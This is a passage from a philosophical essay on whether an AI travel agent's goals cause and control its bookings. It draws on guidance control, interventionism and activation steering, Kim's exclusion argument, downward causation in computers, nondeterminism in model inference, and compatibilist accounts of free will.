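Requiring the agent to have chosen its goal in the first place would be too strict. As List points out, nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped our personality, preferences and beliefs. Most of us got our concern for the climate from parents, teachers or the news. Whether we can still revise that concern seems to matter more than where it came from.

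### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of this kind of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one of their examples, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. The learner could not have made the car go left, so she lacks what they call regulative control. But she did steer it right herself, which they call guidance control.

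An agent has guidance control over an action if the process that produces it is the agent's own and responds to reasons. To test whether the process responds to reasons, we hold it fixed (ordinary deliberation, for instance) and ask what the agent would have done if the reasons had been different. Fischer and Ravizza require the process to be *receptive* to reasons, which means that an agent using it would recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense to other people. An agent that treated a €100 saving as a good reason to fly, but not a €200 saving, would fail this requirement. They also require the process to be *reactive*, which means that the agent would act on the reasons it recognises. This requirement is much weaker, because the process only has to lead the agent to act differently for a good reason in at least one possible situation.

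The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that reacting to one reason is not enough for control. He imagines a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man reacts to that reason, but we would hardly say that staying at home is under his control.

Three versions of the travel agent show why these requirements matter. On ordinary trips, all three match the earlier table, booking the train in 10 per cent of runs at setting 0 and rising to 95 per cent at setting 3. The figures below, also invented, show how often each version books the train when we keep the setting at 3 but change the circumstances.

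| Situation | Flexible agent | Agent with a fixed goal | Agent that just books trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A delay would make the customer miss an operation, and the train is often late | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| An old diesel train would emit more than the flight | 5% | 5% | 95% |

The agent in the last column responds to neither change. It probably has no low-emissions goal, just a tendency to book trains. The agent with a fixed goal responds to reasons about how to keep emissions low, but nothing about the customer's situation makes it weigh emissions against her health. It has some control over how it pursues its goal but very little over whether to pursue it. Only the flexible agent comes close to guidance control. We could not have told the three apart by strengthening and weakening the goal on ordinary trips.

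Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own. They say people make a process theirs by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. It is unclear what would count as taking responsibility in a language model. A model can easily write "I take full responsibility", but that shows little about how it sees itself. Fischer and Ravizza require this ownership, and the recognition of some moral reasons, because their subject is moral responsibility. Causal control may need only responsiveness to reasons.

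A mental state can also cause behaviour without being rational. *Against Explanatory Minimalism in Psychiatry* discusses a passage according to which it is a mistake to insist that causal links between mental states must be rational, even if the exceptions puzzle us. If so, a delusion can cause someone's behaviour, and could even be a control variable for it. So having a control variable doesn't by itself show that a person or system is responding to reasons.

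### What happens when someone else sets the intention?

In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell works with the idea that X causes Y if we can change Y by intervening on X. An intervention here is a change to X that cuts the links between X and its usual causes. As *Loneliness as Cause* explains, this rules out the possibility that one of those causes is really producing the effect. Philosophers sometimes call such an intervention surgical.

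A person's intentions, however, normally come from their own beliefs, desires and reasoning, so an intervention that cuts an intention off from its usual causes also cuts it off from the person's reasons. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses Campbell's argument that this is a serious difficulty, and that interventionism needs amending before we can apply it to psychology. If the only way to find out whether someone's intentions control their actions were to suspend their reasoning, we would be studying them when they are not in control in the ordinary sense.

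Intervening earlier in the process can reduce the problem, because it leaves more of the agent's own reasoning in place. Suppose an engineer fixes the travel agent's goal at setting 3. The agent can no longer decide how much emissions matter, but it still has to compare the train with the flight and choose between them. If the engineer instead fixes the final intention to book the train, the agent only has to work out how to fill in the booking request.

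Some interventions, called soft interventions, leave the usual links intact. Telling a friend how much a flight emits may change her intention, but she can still weigh the information against everything else she knows. In *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, Eronen argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be soft and also "fat-handed" (changing several things at once), and that researchers lack the tools to draw causal conclusions from them. Your friend might book the train because of the emissions, or because she could tell you would disapprove of the flight.

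Adding a sentence about emissions to the travel agent's instructions has the same drawbacks. Steering allows a cleaner cut, but how clean it is depends on how engineers do it. Let $h$ be the agent's activation vector at some layer, and let $v$ be a pattern of length 1 that represents the low-emissions goal. The number $h \cdot v$ then measures how strongly the pattern is present. Engineers can either add a fixed amount $\alpha$ of the pattern or set its strength to a fixed value $c$:

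$$h_{\text{add}} = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_{\text{set}} = h + (c - h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Suppose the strength is normally 3 on an ordinary trip and falls to 1 when the customer mentions her operation. If engineers add 2, the values become 5 and 3. The goal is stronger on both trips, but the customer's message still weakens it. If they set the strength to 5, it is 5 on both trips, and her message no longer affects it at that layer. Setting the value is the surgical intervention, and it is also the one that creates Campbell's difficulty. (The model may still take the operation into account in other ways, for instance through a different pattern that favours the flight.)

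This limits what a steering experiment can tell us about control. If steering the goal from 0 to 3 raised the share of trains from 10 to 95 per cent, that would be good evidence that the goal is a control variable for the booking. It would not show that the agent controls its bookings when nobody is steering it. An instructor who turns a car's second steering wheel can show that the front wheels follow it, but not whether the learner can drive. To test the agent's control, we need to leave the goal alone, give the agent reasons for and against the train, and see whether the strength of the goal changes and the booking changes with it. Researchers have mostly run steering experiments, so we should be careful about inferring control from their results.

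Steering also doesn't always reduce an agent's control. Roskies imagines a man, Harry, whose decisions don't turn into movements because a circuit in his brain is damaged. A neuroscientist detects the signal before the damage and sends a pulse past it, so that Harry can do what he has decided to do. The neuroscientist intervenes in Harry's brain every time he acts, but this restores his agency. Roskies concludes that we should judge an intervention by its effects on a person's capacities. Similarly, if a software fault weakened the travel agent's goal on its way through the network, engineers who restored it to the strength the agent had already computed would be helping the agent act on its own assessment.

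Her advice also helps with the distinction between indirect and direct interventions, which doesn't by itself settle how much control a system has. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes the legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel, who say that indirect interventions reach us through the senses and pass through our psychology, while direct ones reach the brain by another route. Prompting a model looks indirect and steering it looks direct. People generally have more control over what they consciously hear or read, so we might expect an AI system to keep more control when we prompt it. But a prompt can also bypass a system's reasons, as it would if a meaningless string of characters in a customer's message made the travel agent book a flight every time.

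Finally, someone might object that all of a model's goals come from outside, since developers train it and customers prompt it. Philosophers discuss a human version of this in the case of Ernie, an agent whom someone else designed from the beginning. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes how Deery and Nahmias approach the case by asking, roughly, what would happen to an action if we changed a possible cause or the background conditions. It argues that their account has trouble with people whom others manipulate later in life. For the travel agent, original training and later manipulation can have different effects on control. Training may have given it a concern for emissions that it can still set aside for a customer's operation. An employee who locks that concern at setting 3 takes this ability away, even if the agent books the same trains.

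## Do the low-level mechanisms leave any work for high-level states?

Testing whether the travel agent's goal controls its bookings makes sense only if a goal can cause something. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that it can't, unless the goal is simply the same thing as the physical state that realizes it. He was writing about human minds. Suppose a woman raises her arm because she intends to stop a taxi. In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

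1. Her intention is distinct from the state of her neurons, because a different neural state could have realized the same intention.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Philosophers call this causal closure.) The movement of her arm is a physical event, so some physical state was sufficient for it, presumably the neural state that realized her intention.
3. If a state is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes that effect. (This is the exclusion principle.)
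4. Her intention therefore did not cause her arm to move.

The support for closure comes mostly from the record of science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, physicists have explained many kinds of events without needing a separate mental cause, so it seems unlikely that they will need one for the rest. The exclusion principle is appealing because denying it seems to make every human action like a death by firing squad, in which several bullets arrive at once and any one of them would have been enough. The intention and the neural state would each be a sufficient cause of the action.

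In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) presents the problem as four claims that can't all be true: mental properties are distinct from physical ones, physical explanations are complete, mental states cause things, and a complete explanation excludes any other. Anyone who wants to keep mental causation has to reject one of the other three. Some philosophers reject distinctness, holding that human pain is one physical state and octopus pain another, and that the two have little in common besides the name. Weslake, like List and Menzies, rejects the exclusion claim.

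The argument applies almost unchanged to the travel agent. When the agent booked the train to Milan, its activation pattern was g1, one of the four patterns that realize the low-emissions goal in the invented example. Together with the weights and the rule for picking tokens, g1 was sufficient for the booking. The goal is distinct from g1, because g2, g3 or g4 would have realized it too. So, by the exclusion principle, the goal did not cause the booking.

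The complete explanation can come from something other than physics. Weslake notes that philosophers have also used biology, neuroscience and the purely "syntactic" processes of cognitive science in this role. For a language model, we can use the arithmetic, and the case for its completeness is unusually strong because anyone with the weights, the input and the random draws can recompute the output.

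### When the goal and its realizer can both be causes

List and Menzies reply that a state can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. In the eight-pattern example, g1 was sufficient for the booking but didn't make the difference to it. They also reject the comparison with a firing squad, where we can ask what one bullet would have done alone because each soldier could have fired without the others. Since g1 realizes the goal whenever it occurs, we can't ask what it would have done without the goal.

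A defender of exclusion could retreat to a revised principle, which says that a high-level state and its realizer can't both be difference-making causes of the same effect. List and Menzies work out when this is true. Their compatibility result, applied to the travel agent, is that the goal and g1 both make a difference to the booking if and only if:

1. the agent books the train in all the closest situations where it has the goal,
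2. it doesn't book the train in any of the closest situations where it lacks the goal, and
3. among the closest situations without g1, it doesn't book the train in any where it still has the goal.

The proof starts with the presence condition. The agent actually has g1, and every situation with g1 is also a situation with the goal, so the closest situations with g1 are among the closest situations with the goal. If the agent takes the train in all the closest situations with the goal, it also does so in all the closest situations with g1, and both the goal and g1 meet the condition. The absence condition for g1 concerns the closest situations without g1. In some of them the agent may lack the goal, and condition 2 rules out the train. In the rest, another pattern realizes the goal, and condition 3 rules out the train.

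If condition 3 fails while the other two hold, the goal makes a difference and g1 doesn't. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the high-level cause excludes the low-level one. It happens when the goal's effect is realization-insensitive, meaning that the agent would still book the train if the goal had a slightly different realizer. Kim's argument requires upwards exclusion, in which g1 makes a difference and the goal doesn't. This can happen because the agent sometimes wouldn't book the train if the goal had another realizer. It can also happen because the agent would still have booked the train without the goal, in situations less similar to the actual one than those without g1.

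Whether low-level causes exclude high-level ones depends on the system, so we can't settle it just by thinking about the concept of a cause.

### Three versions of the travel agent

Three versions of the invented agent show how the results can differ. In each, the actual pattern is g1, and patterns h1 to h4, which don't realize the goal, lead to the flight.

| Version | What the agent books under g1 to g4 | Which of these patterns count as closest | Does the goal make a difference? | Does g1 make a difference? |
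|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Train under all four | All four | Yes | No |
| B | Train under g1, flight under g2, g3 and g4 | All four | No | Yes |
| C | Train under g1, flight under g2, g3 and g4 | Only g1 | Yes | Yes |

Version A is the agent from the original example, and it is a case of downwards exclusion.

Version B could arise if g1 occurs when the emissions figures come last in the search results, and the other g patterns occur when the figures come earlier. In all four cases the agent has the goal and recommends coaches over hire cars, but it books the train only when the figures come last. The goal then fails the presence condition, because under g2 the agent has it but books the flight. Pattern g1 meets both conditions, so this is upwards exclusion, and Kim's conclusion is correct in this case.

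In version C, the actual situation is the only closest one in which the agent has the goal, and there it books the train. If the agent had lacked the goal, or had any pattern other than g1, it would have booked the flight. The goal and g1 therefore both make a difference to which booking it makes.

The agents in B and C have the same weights and would make the same booking in every possible situation. B and C differ only in how similar we take g2, g3 and g4 to be to what actually happened. An experimenter can find out that the agent books the flight under g2, but she can't learn from more runs of the agent whether g2 is close enough to count.

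List and Menzies say the choice depends on context, and they cite Woodward's observation that sciences have their own rules about it. Economists, for instance, sometimes require a fundamental causal relation to hold despite changes in what people know and in relative costs. List and Menzies similarly suggest that sciences such as psychology typically require a high-level cause to still have its effect when its physical realization changes.

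Their suggestion counts against version C. If the effect has to persist when the realizer changes, then g2, g3 and g4 are among the closest situations, as in version B, and the goal is not a cause. Version B seems to describe this agent better. If the travel company believed that the goal caused the booking, it would expect the agent to book a train whenever the agent had the goal, and it would be wrong under three of the four patterns.

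### Does a cause have to produce its effect?

Kim would have rejected difference-making as the relevant kind of causation. He had in mind production, in which a cause generates its effect. List and Menzies quote him as calling production "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". On this view, g1 could produce the booking while the goal only accompanied it, even if the booking would not have happened without the goal.

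List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. Kim refers to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who treats it as too basic to define. Woodward suggested that one event might count as producing another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of background conditions. But by that standard, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not getting pregnant, although the pill makes no difference. List and Menzies conclude that production in this sense isn't causation.

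Their reply answers only one reading of "production". On another reading, a cause produces its effect by passing something on to it, such as energy. The goal of low emissions passes on no energy, but neither does a multiplication or an activation value. Only the charge moving through the chip does. So a critic who uses this reading can't say that the arithmetic caused the booking and the goal didn't.

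Control also does not seem to require production of this kind. Suppose the travel agent decides that no connection is acceptable and doesn't book anything. Nothing passes from the agent to the railway company, yet the agent may well have controlled whether a booking took place.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. They call physical states causally *efficacious* and high-level states causally *relevant*. By "relevant" they mean, roughly, that a high-level state can explain behaviour because the physical states that realize it produce that behaviour. Someone who accepts this could deny that the travel agent's goal is efficacious and still grant the agent causal control, because List defines causal control in terms of difference-making.

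### Can anyone change the goal without changing the activations?

Michael Baumgartner, another philosopher, raised an objection that doesn't depend on production. He aimed it at interventionism, the theory on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Weslake sets out the reasoning in detail. For the travel agent, it comes to this:

1. If the goal causes the booking, some intervention on the goal would change the booking.
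2. An intervention on the goal must affect the booking only through the goal.
3. Anything that changes the goal also changes the activations that realize it.
4. Those activations affect the booking themselves, so the change reaches the booking by a route that bypasses the goal.
5. Nothing therefore counts as an intervention on the goal, and the goal is not a cause.

The objection applies to any two variables where one fixes the other, so it doesn't assume closure and would still apply if physics turned out to be incomplete.

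Woodward denies that his definitions, properly understood, have this result. He also questions whether a cause has to make a difference beyond the one its realizer makes, using cases where two variables are logically connected. Suppose we want to know whether a ticket price below €100 makes the agent more likely to book. We can't lower the price below €100 while holding the exact price at €120, but we wouldn't conclude that prices below €100 can't affect bookings. We can always define new variables that are logically connected to a given one in this way, so if we had to hold them all fixed, nothing would count as a cause.

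Weslake changes the definition of an intervention. Interventionists represent causes in a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Weslake lets two variables appear in the same model only if they can be set independently. The goal and the exact activation pattern fail this test, because nobody can set the pattern to g1 and the goal to "absent". He then requires that an intervention on the goal affect the booking only through the goal, in every model that contains all three. The exact activations don't appear in any such model, so they no longer count as a separate route.

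Weslake argues that this rule, which could look ad hoc, follows from the purpose of an experiment. Experiments are meant to rule out other possible causes, and an experimenter can control for something only if she can vary it separately. Scientists already work this way when they test whether heating a gas raises its pressure. They don't try to keep every molecule moving as before, since that would stop them from heating the gas. Weslake's arguments show that a coherent version of interventionism can treat both the goal and its realizer as causes, though he doesn't claim that the arguments are decisive.

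### The pocket calculator

Weslake finds a different weakness in interventionism. His answer to Baumgartner assumes that the low-level state sufficient for the action also fixes the mental state. Many philosophers deny this because they think what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. Similarly, the travel agent's state g1 may count as directed at low emissions only because the training text connected certain words with real trains and planes.

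In that case, changing the history can change the goal while the activations stay fixed. A network with the same activations and a different history would still book the train, so the goal makes no difference here. But if we keep the history fixed, we can change the goal only by changing the activations, and that may change the booking. Under interventionism, the goal counts as a cause because it makes a difference in at least one suitable model.

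But a pocket calculator has the same structure. What its states mean depends on its circuits and on how people interpret them. If everyone began to read the numeral 5 as six, the calculator would light up the same segments as before. If we keep the interpretation fixed, however, we can change what its states mean only by changing the circuits' states, which can change the display. By the same reasoning, the meanings would cause the display, which Weslake, following the philosopher Michael Rescorla, thinks is clearly wrong.

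We can't solve the problem by rejecting every case with this structure. Air causes a match to light, even though the match would still light if we kept the oxygen fixed and varied the other gases. Weslake concludes that interventionists must explain why minds are like the air and not like the calculator. We need such an explanation for the travel agent at least as much as for a person, because a critic can easily say that the agent is just a larger calculator. But that objection is about whether the goal belongs to the agent or only to people's interpretation of the agent, and a critic can raise it without using the exclusion principle.

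### What physical closure rules out

Closure is the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. It allows the effect to have other causes too. Some philosophers use a stronger version that rules out non-physical causes, but anyone who doubts the exclusion principle will want a separate argument for that version.

Closure still counts against some supposed mental causes. Weslake states it as the claim that if we add mental variables to a complete physical model, no causal path will lead from them to the effect. Suppose someone says the travel agent has a soul that cares about the climate but leaves no trace in its weights, activations or input. If the soul changed while the arithmetic stayed the same, the booking would stay the same too, so the soul would have no effect on it.

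By contrast, a goal that supervenes on the activations can't vary independently of them, so we can't add it to a causal model that already contains the exact activations. We therefore can't use closure to show that the goal is causally idle, and a defender of the agent's goal doesn't have to find anything that the arithmetic leaves undetermined.

### Once the goal is set

In versions B and C, the result depended on how we measured similarity. Woodward's condition in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance* avoids much of this difficulty. He says we may replace many low-level variables with a few high-level ones if, once we have set the high-level variables, further changes to the low-level ones that are consistent with those settings don't change the effect. The low-level variables are then conditionally irrelevant.

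Let $x$ and $x'$ be any two activation patterns, $U(x)$ the strength of the goal under pattern $x$, and $E(x)$ the booking that follows. The details of the pattern are conditionally irrelevant if

$$U(x) = U(x') \;\Rightarrow\; E(x) = E(x').$$

If bookings vary from run to run, $E(x)$ is instead the probability of booking the train. Changing the goal's strength must also change the booking.

Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the example of a gas. An enormous number of molecular arrangements give the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, the arrangement makes almost no further difference to the pressure. If different arrangements at the same temperature led to very different pressures, "set the temperature to 20 degrees" would be an ambiguous instruction, and Woodward would not count temperature as a cause of the pressure.

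The travel agent meets the condition in version A. It fails in B and C, because telling an engineer to give the agent the goal would not settle whether it books the train. Two agents that behave identically therefore get the same answer. Someone still has to judge which patterns to test and how much variation to tolerate. Woodward requires only that nearly all realizers have the same effect, so a few odd patterns among thousands would not disqualify the goal.

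Woodward can still count g1 as a cause in version A. He claims only that if the agent has the goal, it doesn't matter which of the goal's realizers it has.

Defenders of exclusion could point out that once we know the pattern is g1, learning that the agent has the goal doesn't help us predict the booking either. But that is true of every high-level state that supervenes on a low-level one, so it can't show whether this goal is idle. The exact pattern, by contrast, becomes irrelevant only in some systems. *Autonomy generalised* uses this kind of irrelevance to explain why people can do good work in biology or psychology without studying physics.

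An almost empty state such as "having any pattern that leads to the train" also meets the condition. Woodward suspects that a genuine high-level cause must also be something we can measure or manipulate by high-level means, as we can heat a gas by placing it in warm surroundings, but he says he doesn't know how to state this precisely. A sentence about emissions in the travel agent's instructions might be such a means. If that one sentence reliably produced one or another of the g patterns, we would have some reason to treat them as a single state.

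### "It is only the algorithm"

The exclusion argument threatens any property that different physical states can realize, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. That includes algorithms, which are themselves high-level states. So the argument doesn't support the claim, often made by people who think the travel agent's goal has no effect, that the algorithm alone causes the agent's actions.

Suppose g1 leaves the goal with no causal role. Pattern g1 is a list of numbers, and different chips realize the same numbers with different voltages. By the same reasoning, the voltages leave g1 with no causal role. Many arrangements of electrons in a circuit can produce the same voltage, so the electrons leave the voltage with no causal role either. The argument applies to the weights as well as the activations, since both are numbers that hardware can store in different ways.

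Weslake describes the same regress in the sciences. Physics is complete with respect to biology, biology with respect to neuroscience, and so on upwards, so if exclusion is a problem for minds, it is a problem for everything above the most complete level. He notes that Kim disagreed. Another worry is that if no level is fundamental, each level loses its causes to the one below, and there seems to be no causation left at any level.

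A critic who says "it is only the algorithm" can apply the exclusion principle at every level, but then the algorithm causes nothing either, and neither do viruses, earthquakes or her own intentions. This position is consistent, and some philosophers are willing to question whether the special sciences describe real causes. Otherwise, she needs a reason why the algorithm is still a cause. She might say that its numbers are identical with the voltages on a given chip, or that it doesn't matter which voltages realize them. But she would then have to explain why the goal can't likewise be identical with pattern g1 on a given occasion, or why it matters which pattern realizes the goal.

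A better argument for her would be that engineers can specify exactly which voltages stand for which numbers, while nobody can yet specify as confidently which activations realize the goal of low emissions. That is a good reason to doubt that the agent has the goal, but not to think that the goal would have no effect on what the agent does if it had it.

### What is special about computers?

Some of the case for high-level causes is stronger for computers, because engineers design them so that one program can run on different hardware. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (Ellis and Drossel, 2019) argues that a program controls the electrons in a chip. If we load a different program onto the same machine, electrons flow through different transistors at different times.

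They trace how this happens. Compilers and interpreters, which are programs that translate other programs, turn the high-level instructions into machine code. The machine code determines the voltage $V(t)$ at the control terminal (the "gate") of each transistor. If $V(t)$ is above a threshold, current flows through the transistor, and otherwise it doesn't. The voltage also appears in the physical description of the electrons, where it adds a term to their energy:

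$$H_V(t) = \sum_i e\,V(\mathbf{r}_i, t).$$

Here $e$ is the charge of an electron and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position of electron $i$. So the program has its effect through ordinary electrical forces, by setting voltages.

One of Ellis and Drossel's examples is Bubblesort, a procedure that puts a list in order by swapping neighbouring items until none are out of place. Programmers can write it in C++, Python or assembly language, and the resulting electron flows differ, but the list always ends up sorted. Ellis and Drossel therefore say that the effective cause at the lower level is the whole class of states that would sort the list, not one particular state.

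This works partly because a transistor has a threshold. A voltage slightly above the threshold and one well above it both switch the transistor on, so small differences in voltage don't spread to the next step. In Woodward's terms, engineers have made the exact voltage conditionally irrelevant, given whether the transistor is on or off.

Ellis and Drossel go further and claim that physics alone is not causally complete. They argue that physicists can't derive how a transistor behaves from the basic equations for ions and electrons without adding approximations and facts about its structure. They also point out that the state of a computer before anyone loads a program doesn't determine what it will do afterwards. A cash machine's withdrawal limit, for example, depends on an agreement between the customer and the bank.

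These arguments don't show that closure is false. The program and the customer's message come from outside the computer, but they arrive as keystrokes and signals, which are physical events, and closure applies to the physical world as a whole. A transistor's behaviour may be hard to derive because of limits on what physicists can calculate, even if the physical facts are sufficient to produce it. Ellis and Drossel themselves accept that once the program and all its data are in memory, the outcome is fixed. Whether that leaves the agent any alternatives is a question about determinism. Why Evolution Is True's *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will* (2020), written in a dispute about human choice, also denies that there is any evidence for top-down causation that operates free of physics.

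The more modest claim, that changing the program changes the electron flows, doesn't require any gap in physics. Woodward defends downward causation in this sense, and adds that cause and effect must be distinct variables, so we shouldn't picture a whole pushing its own parts around. The travel agent's goal can affect later activations, the next token and eventually the voltages in the railway company's server, but not the activations that realize it at that moment.

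Ellis and Drossel hold that all the levels of a computer are equally effective, because compilers and interpreters preserve a program's logic as they translate it. This is a good reason to think the travel agent's arithmetic makes a difference to its bookings, whichever chip it runs on. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the agent's goal, because no compiler translated "keep emissions low" into the weights. Training adjusted the weights to improve the model's outputs, and it could have produced an agent like version A or version B. To find out which, someone has to give the agent the same goal through different activations and see what it books.

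## Can a system control its actions if its algorithm fixes them?

Even if the travel agent's goal can cause its bookings, determinism might still rule out control over them. Given the weights, the text and the rule for picking tokens, perhaps the agent could only have booked the train. How far this is true depends on how the model runs.

### What a running model leaves open

Software that always picks the most probable token is using greedy decoding, also called running at "temperature 0". Software that samples tokens needs random numbers, which it usually gets from a pseudorandom generator. This procedure turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that looks random. The same seed produces the same sequence, so a model that samples this way is still deterministic if we count the seed as an input.

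Even greedy runs vary in practice, as mentioned earlier. The cause is that computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

A language-model service processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

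Researchers disagree somewhat about whether chance plays a part. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the varying order in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* to how a chip schedules its parallel threads, which could differ each time. Thinking Machines replies that a model's normal operations don't depend on which thread finishes first. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) support this reply in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and its top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the text alone a second time, nothing changed.

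One changed token can greatly affect what an agent does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the same 500 tasks, depending on the run. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then used different strategies. The agents' tools may have caused some of this variation.

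| How the software picks tokens | What fixes the output, besides the weights and the text |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The chip, the software and the batch |
| Sampling with a pseudorandom generator | All of these and the seed |
| Sampling with a truly random physical source | Nothing fixes it completely |

Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that changing only the software component that computes attention altered the text for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. But if we hold everything in the middle row fixed and the travel agent's tools return the same results, the agent can make only one booking.

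### Control without alternatives

A system can have causal control, as List defines it, even if its algorithm fixes its actions. In the eight-pattern example, each pattern always led to the same booking, and the goal still made the difference. Determinism threatens a different requirement on List's checklist, that the agent have alternative possibilities.

Compatibilists think free will and determinism can both be true. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Some compatibilists think a choice can be free even if the person couldn't have done otherwise. Daniel Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. We regard the refusal as Luther's own free choice, even if he was right that he couldn't do anything else. List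 thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

Other compatibilists keep the requirement but interpret it as a conditional. On their view, saying that the travel agent could have booked the flight means that it would have booked it if it had wanted to. The agent easily passes this test. But so does a woman who is terrified of flying, because she would board the plane if she wanted to, even though she can't bring herself to want to.

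List thinks the conditional reading weakens the idea of free will, and he looks for alternatives that are possible even if what the agent wants stays the same. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014), he argues that an agent can have such alternatives even in a deterministic world, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the agent.

### One process, two levels

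Suppose the travel agent is comparing a train with a flight. Call this high-level state A, and suppose that two low-level states, a1 and a2, realize it.

| Low-level state now | High-level state now | Low-level state next | High-level state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A: compares the options | b | B: books the train |
| a2 | A: compares the options | c | C: books the flight |

At the low level, a1 always leads to b and a2 always leads to c, so the process is deterministic. At the high level, A can lead to B or to C. If $f(x)$ is the low-level state that follows $x$, and $H(x)$ is the high-level state that $x$ realizes, then the high-level states that can follow A are

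$$\{H(f(x)) : H(x) = A\} = \{B, C\}.$$

List uses a larger model of the same kind, with six points in time, to show that a deterministic process can be indeterministic at a higher level, even though the higher level supervenes on the lower one. The reverse can also happen. If the travel agent samples its words at random but always books the train, its behavior is deterministic at the level of bookings.

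The high level is not always open. If a1 and a2 both led to the train, then A would determine the booking, and the agent would have no alternative at either level. List accepts that if our best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic, they would refute free will of the kind he defends.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

The usual objection is that A seems to leave the booking open only because we haven't looked closely enough. Anyone who knew the agent was in a1 would know it was going to book the train.

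List replies that the objection merely restates low-level determinism, which he has already granted. High-level indeterminism means the high-level state doesn't determine what follows, and learning that the agent is in a1 doesn't change that. In a 2019 *Nautilus* interview, *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will*, he compares agents with the weather. Meteorologists leave out individual air molecules because they want to explain larger patterns, and at that level today's weather allows several outcomes for later in the week. List argues that if we take their theories seriously, we should accept this openness as real.

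He adds that there may be no fundamental level at which to settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism without contradiction. This is less helpful in the travel agent's case, because we already know that the inputs and settings fix the output at the level of arithmetic, whether or not physics has a bottom level.

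List is right that the openness isn't ignorance. Someone who knew every low-level detail would still agree that some realizers of A lead to the train and others to the flight. It is less clear that this gives the agent an ability. If a1 and a2 are equally common, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(C \mid A \text{ and } a_1) = 0.$$

Both figures are correct. List uses the first to say what the agent could have done on this occasion, while his critics use the second. Similarly, holding a lottery ticket is compatible with both winning and losing, but the holder of a losing ticket was not able to win in any sense that matters for control.

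List would say that the lottery involves chance, while an agent has *options*. Economists and psychologists describe people as choosing among things they could do, and he thinks we should take that description at face value. Weather systems and lotteries have the same structure as the four-state example, so the example can't show by itself that a system has alternatives. It only removes an obstacle to saying so, and the positive case depends on whether the system is best explained as something that chooses.

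In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) uses a probabilistic model to show that physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise, given assumptions he says List is committed to.

### Why a random draw doesn't help

Adding real randomness can give the agent alternatives without giving it control over them. Suppose the model gives the train and the flight a probability of 50 per cent each, whatever its goal is, and a random draw picks one. Both bookings are then possible, but the agent doesn't control which one it makes, because strengthening or removing its goal wouldn't change the probabilities, and the draw is not one of its goals or beliefs. This is true whether the draw comes from a seed or a physical source.

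But randomness doesn't always remove control. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the agent books the train with a probability of 95 per cent if it has the low-emissions goal and 10 per cent if it doesn't. To simplify, suppose the software decides by drawing a single random number between 0 and 1. It books the train if the number is below 0.95 when the agent has the goal, or below 0.10 when it doesn't.

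| Number drawn | Booking with the goal | Booking without the goal | Does the goal make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Train | Train | No |
| 0.10 to 0.95 | Train | Flight | Yes |
| Above 0.95 | Flight | Flight | No |

If we hold the draw fixed, the goal changes which booking the agent makes in 85 per cent of cases. In the other 15 per cent, the agent would have made the same booking without the goal. So the agent has a good deal of control despite the random draw, because the goal changes which draws lead to the train.

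Randomness can still help a system find solutions. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 per cent of tasks when it sampled at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. With different surrounding software, the same model solved 52.9 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 per cent in all five, so on many tasks some attempts succeeded and others failed.

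### Predictable choices

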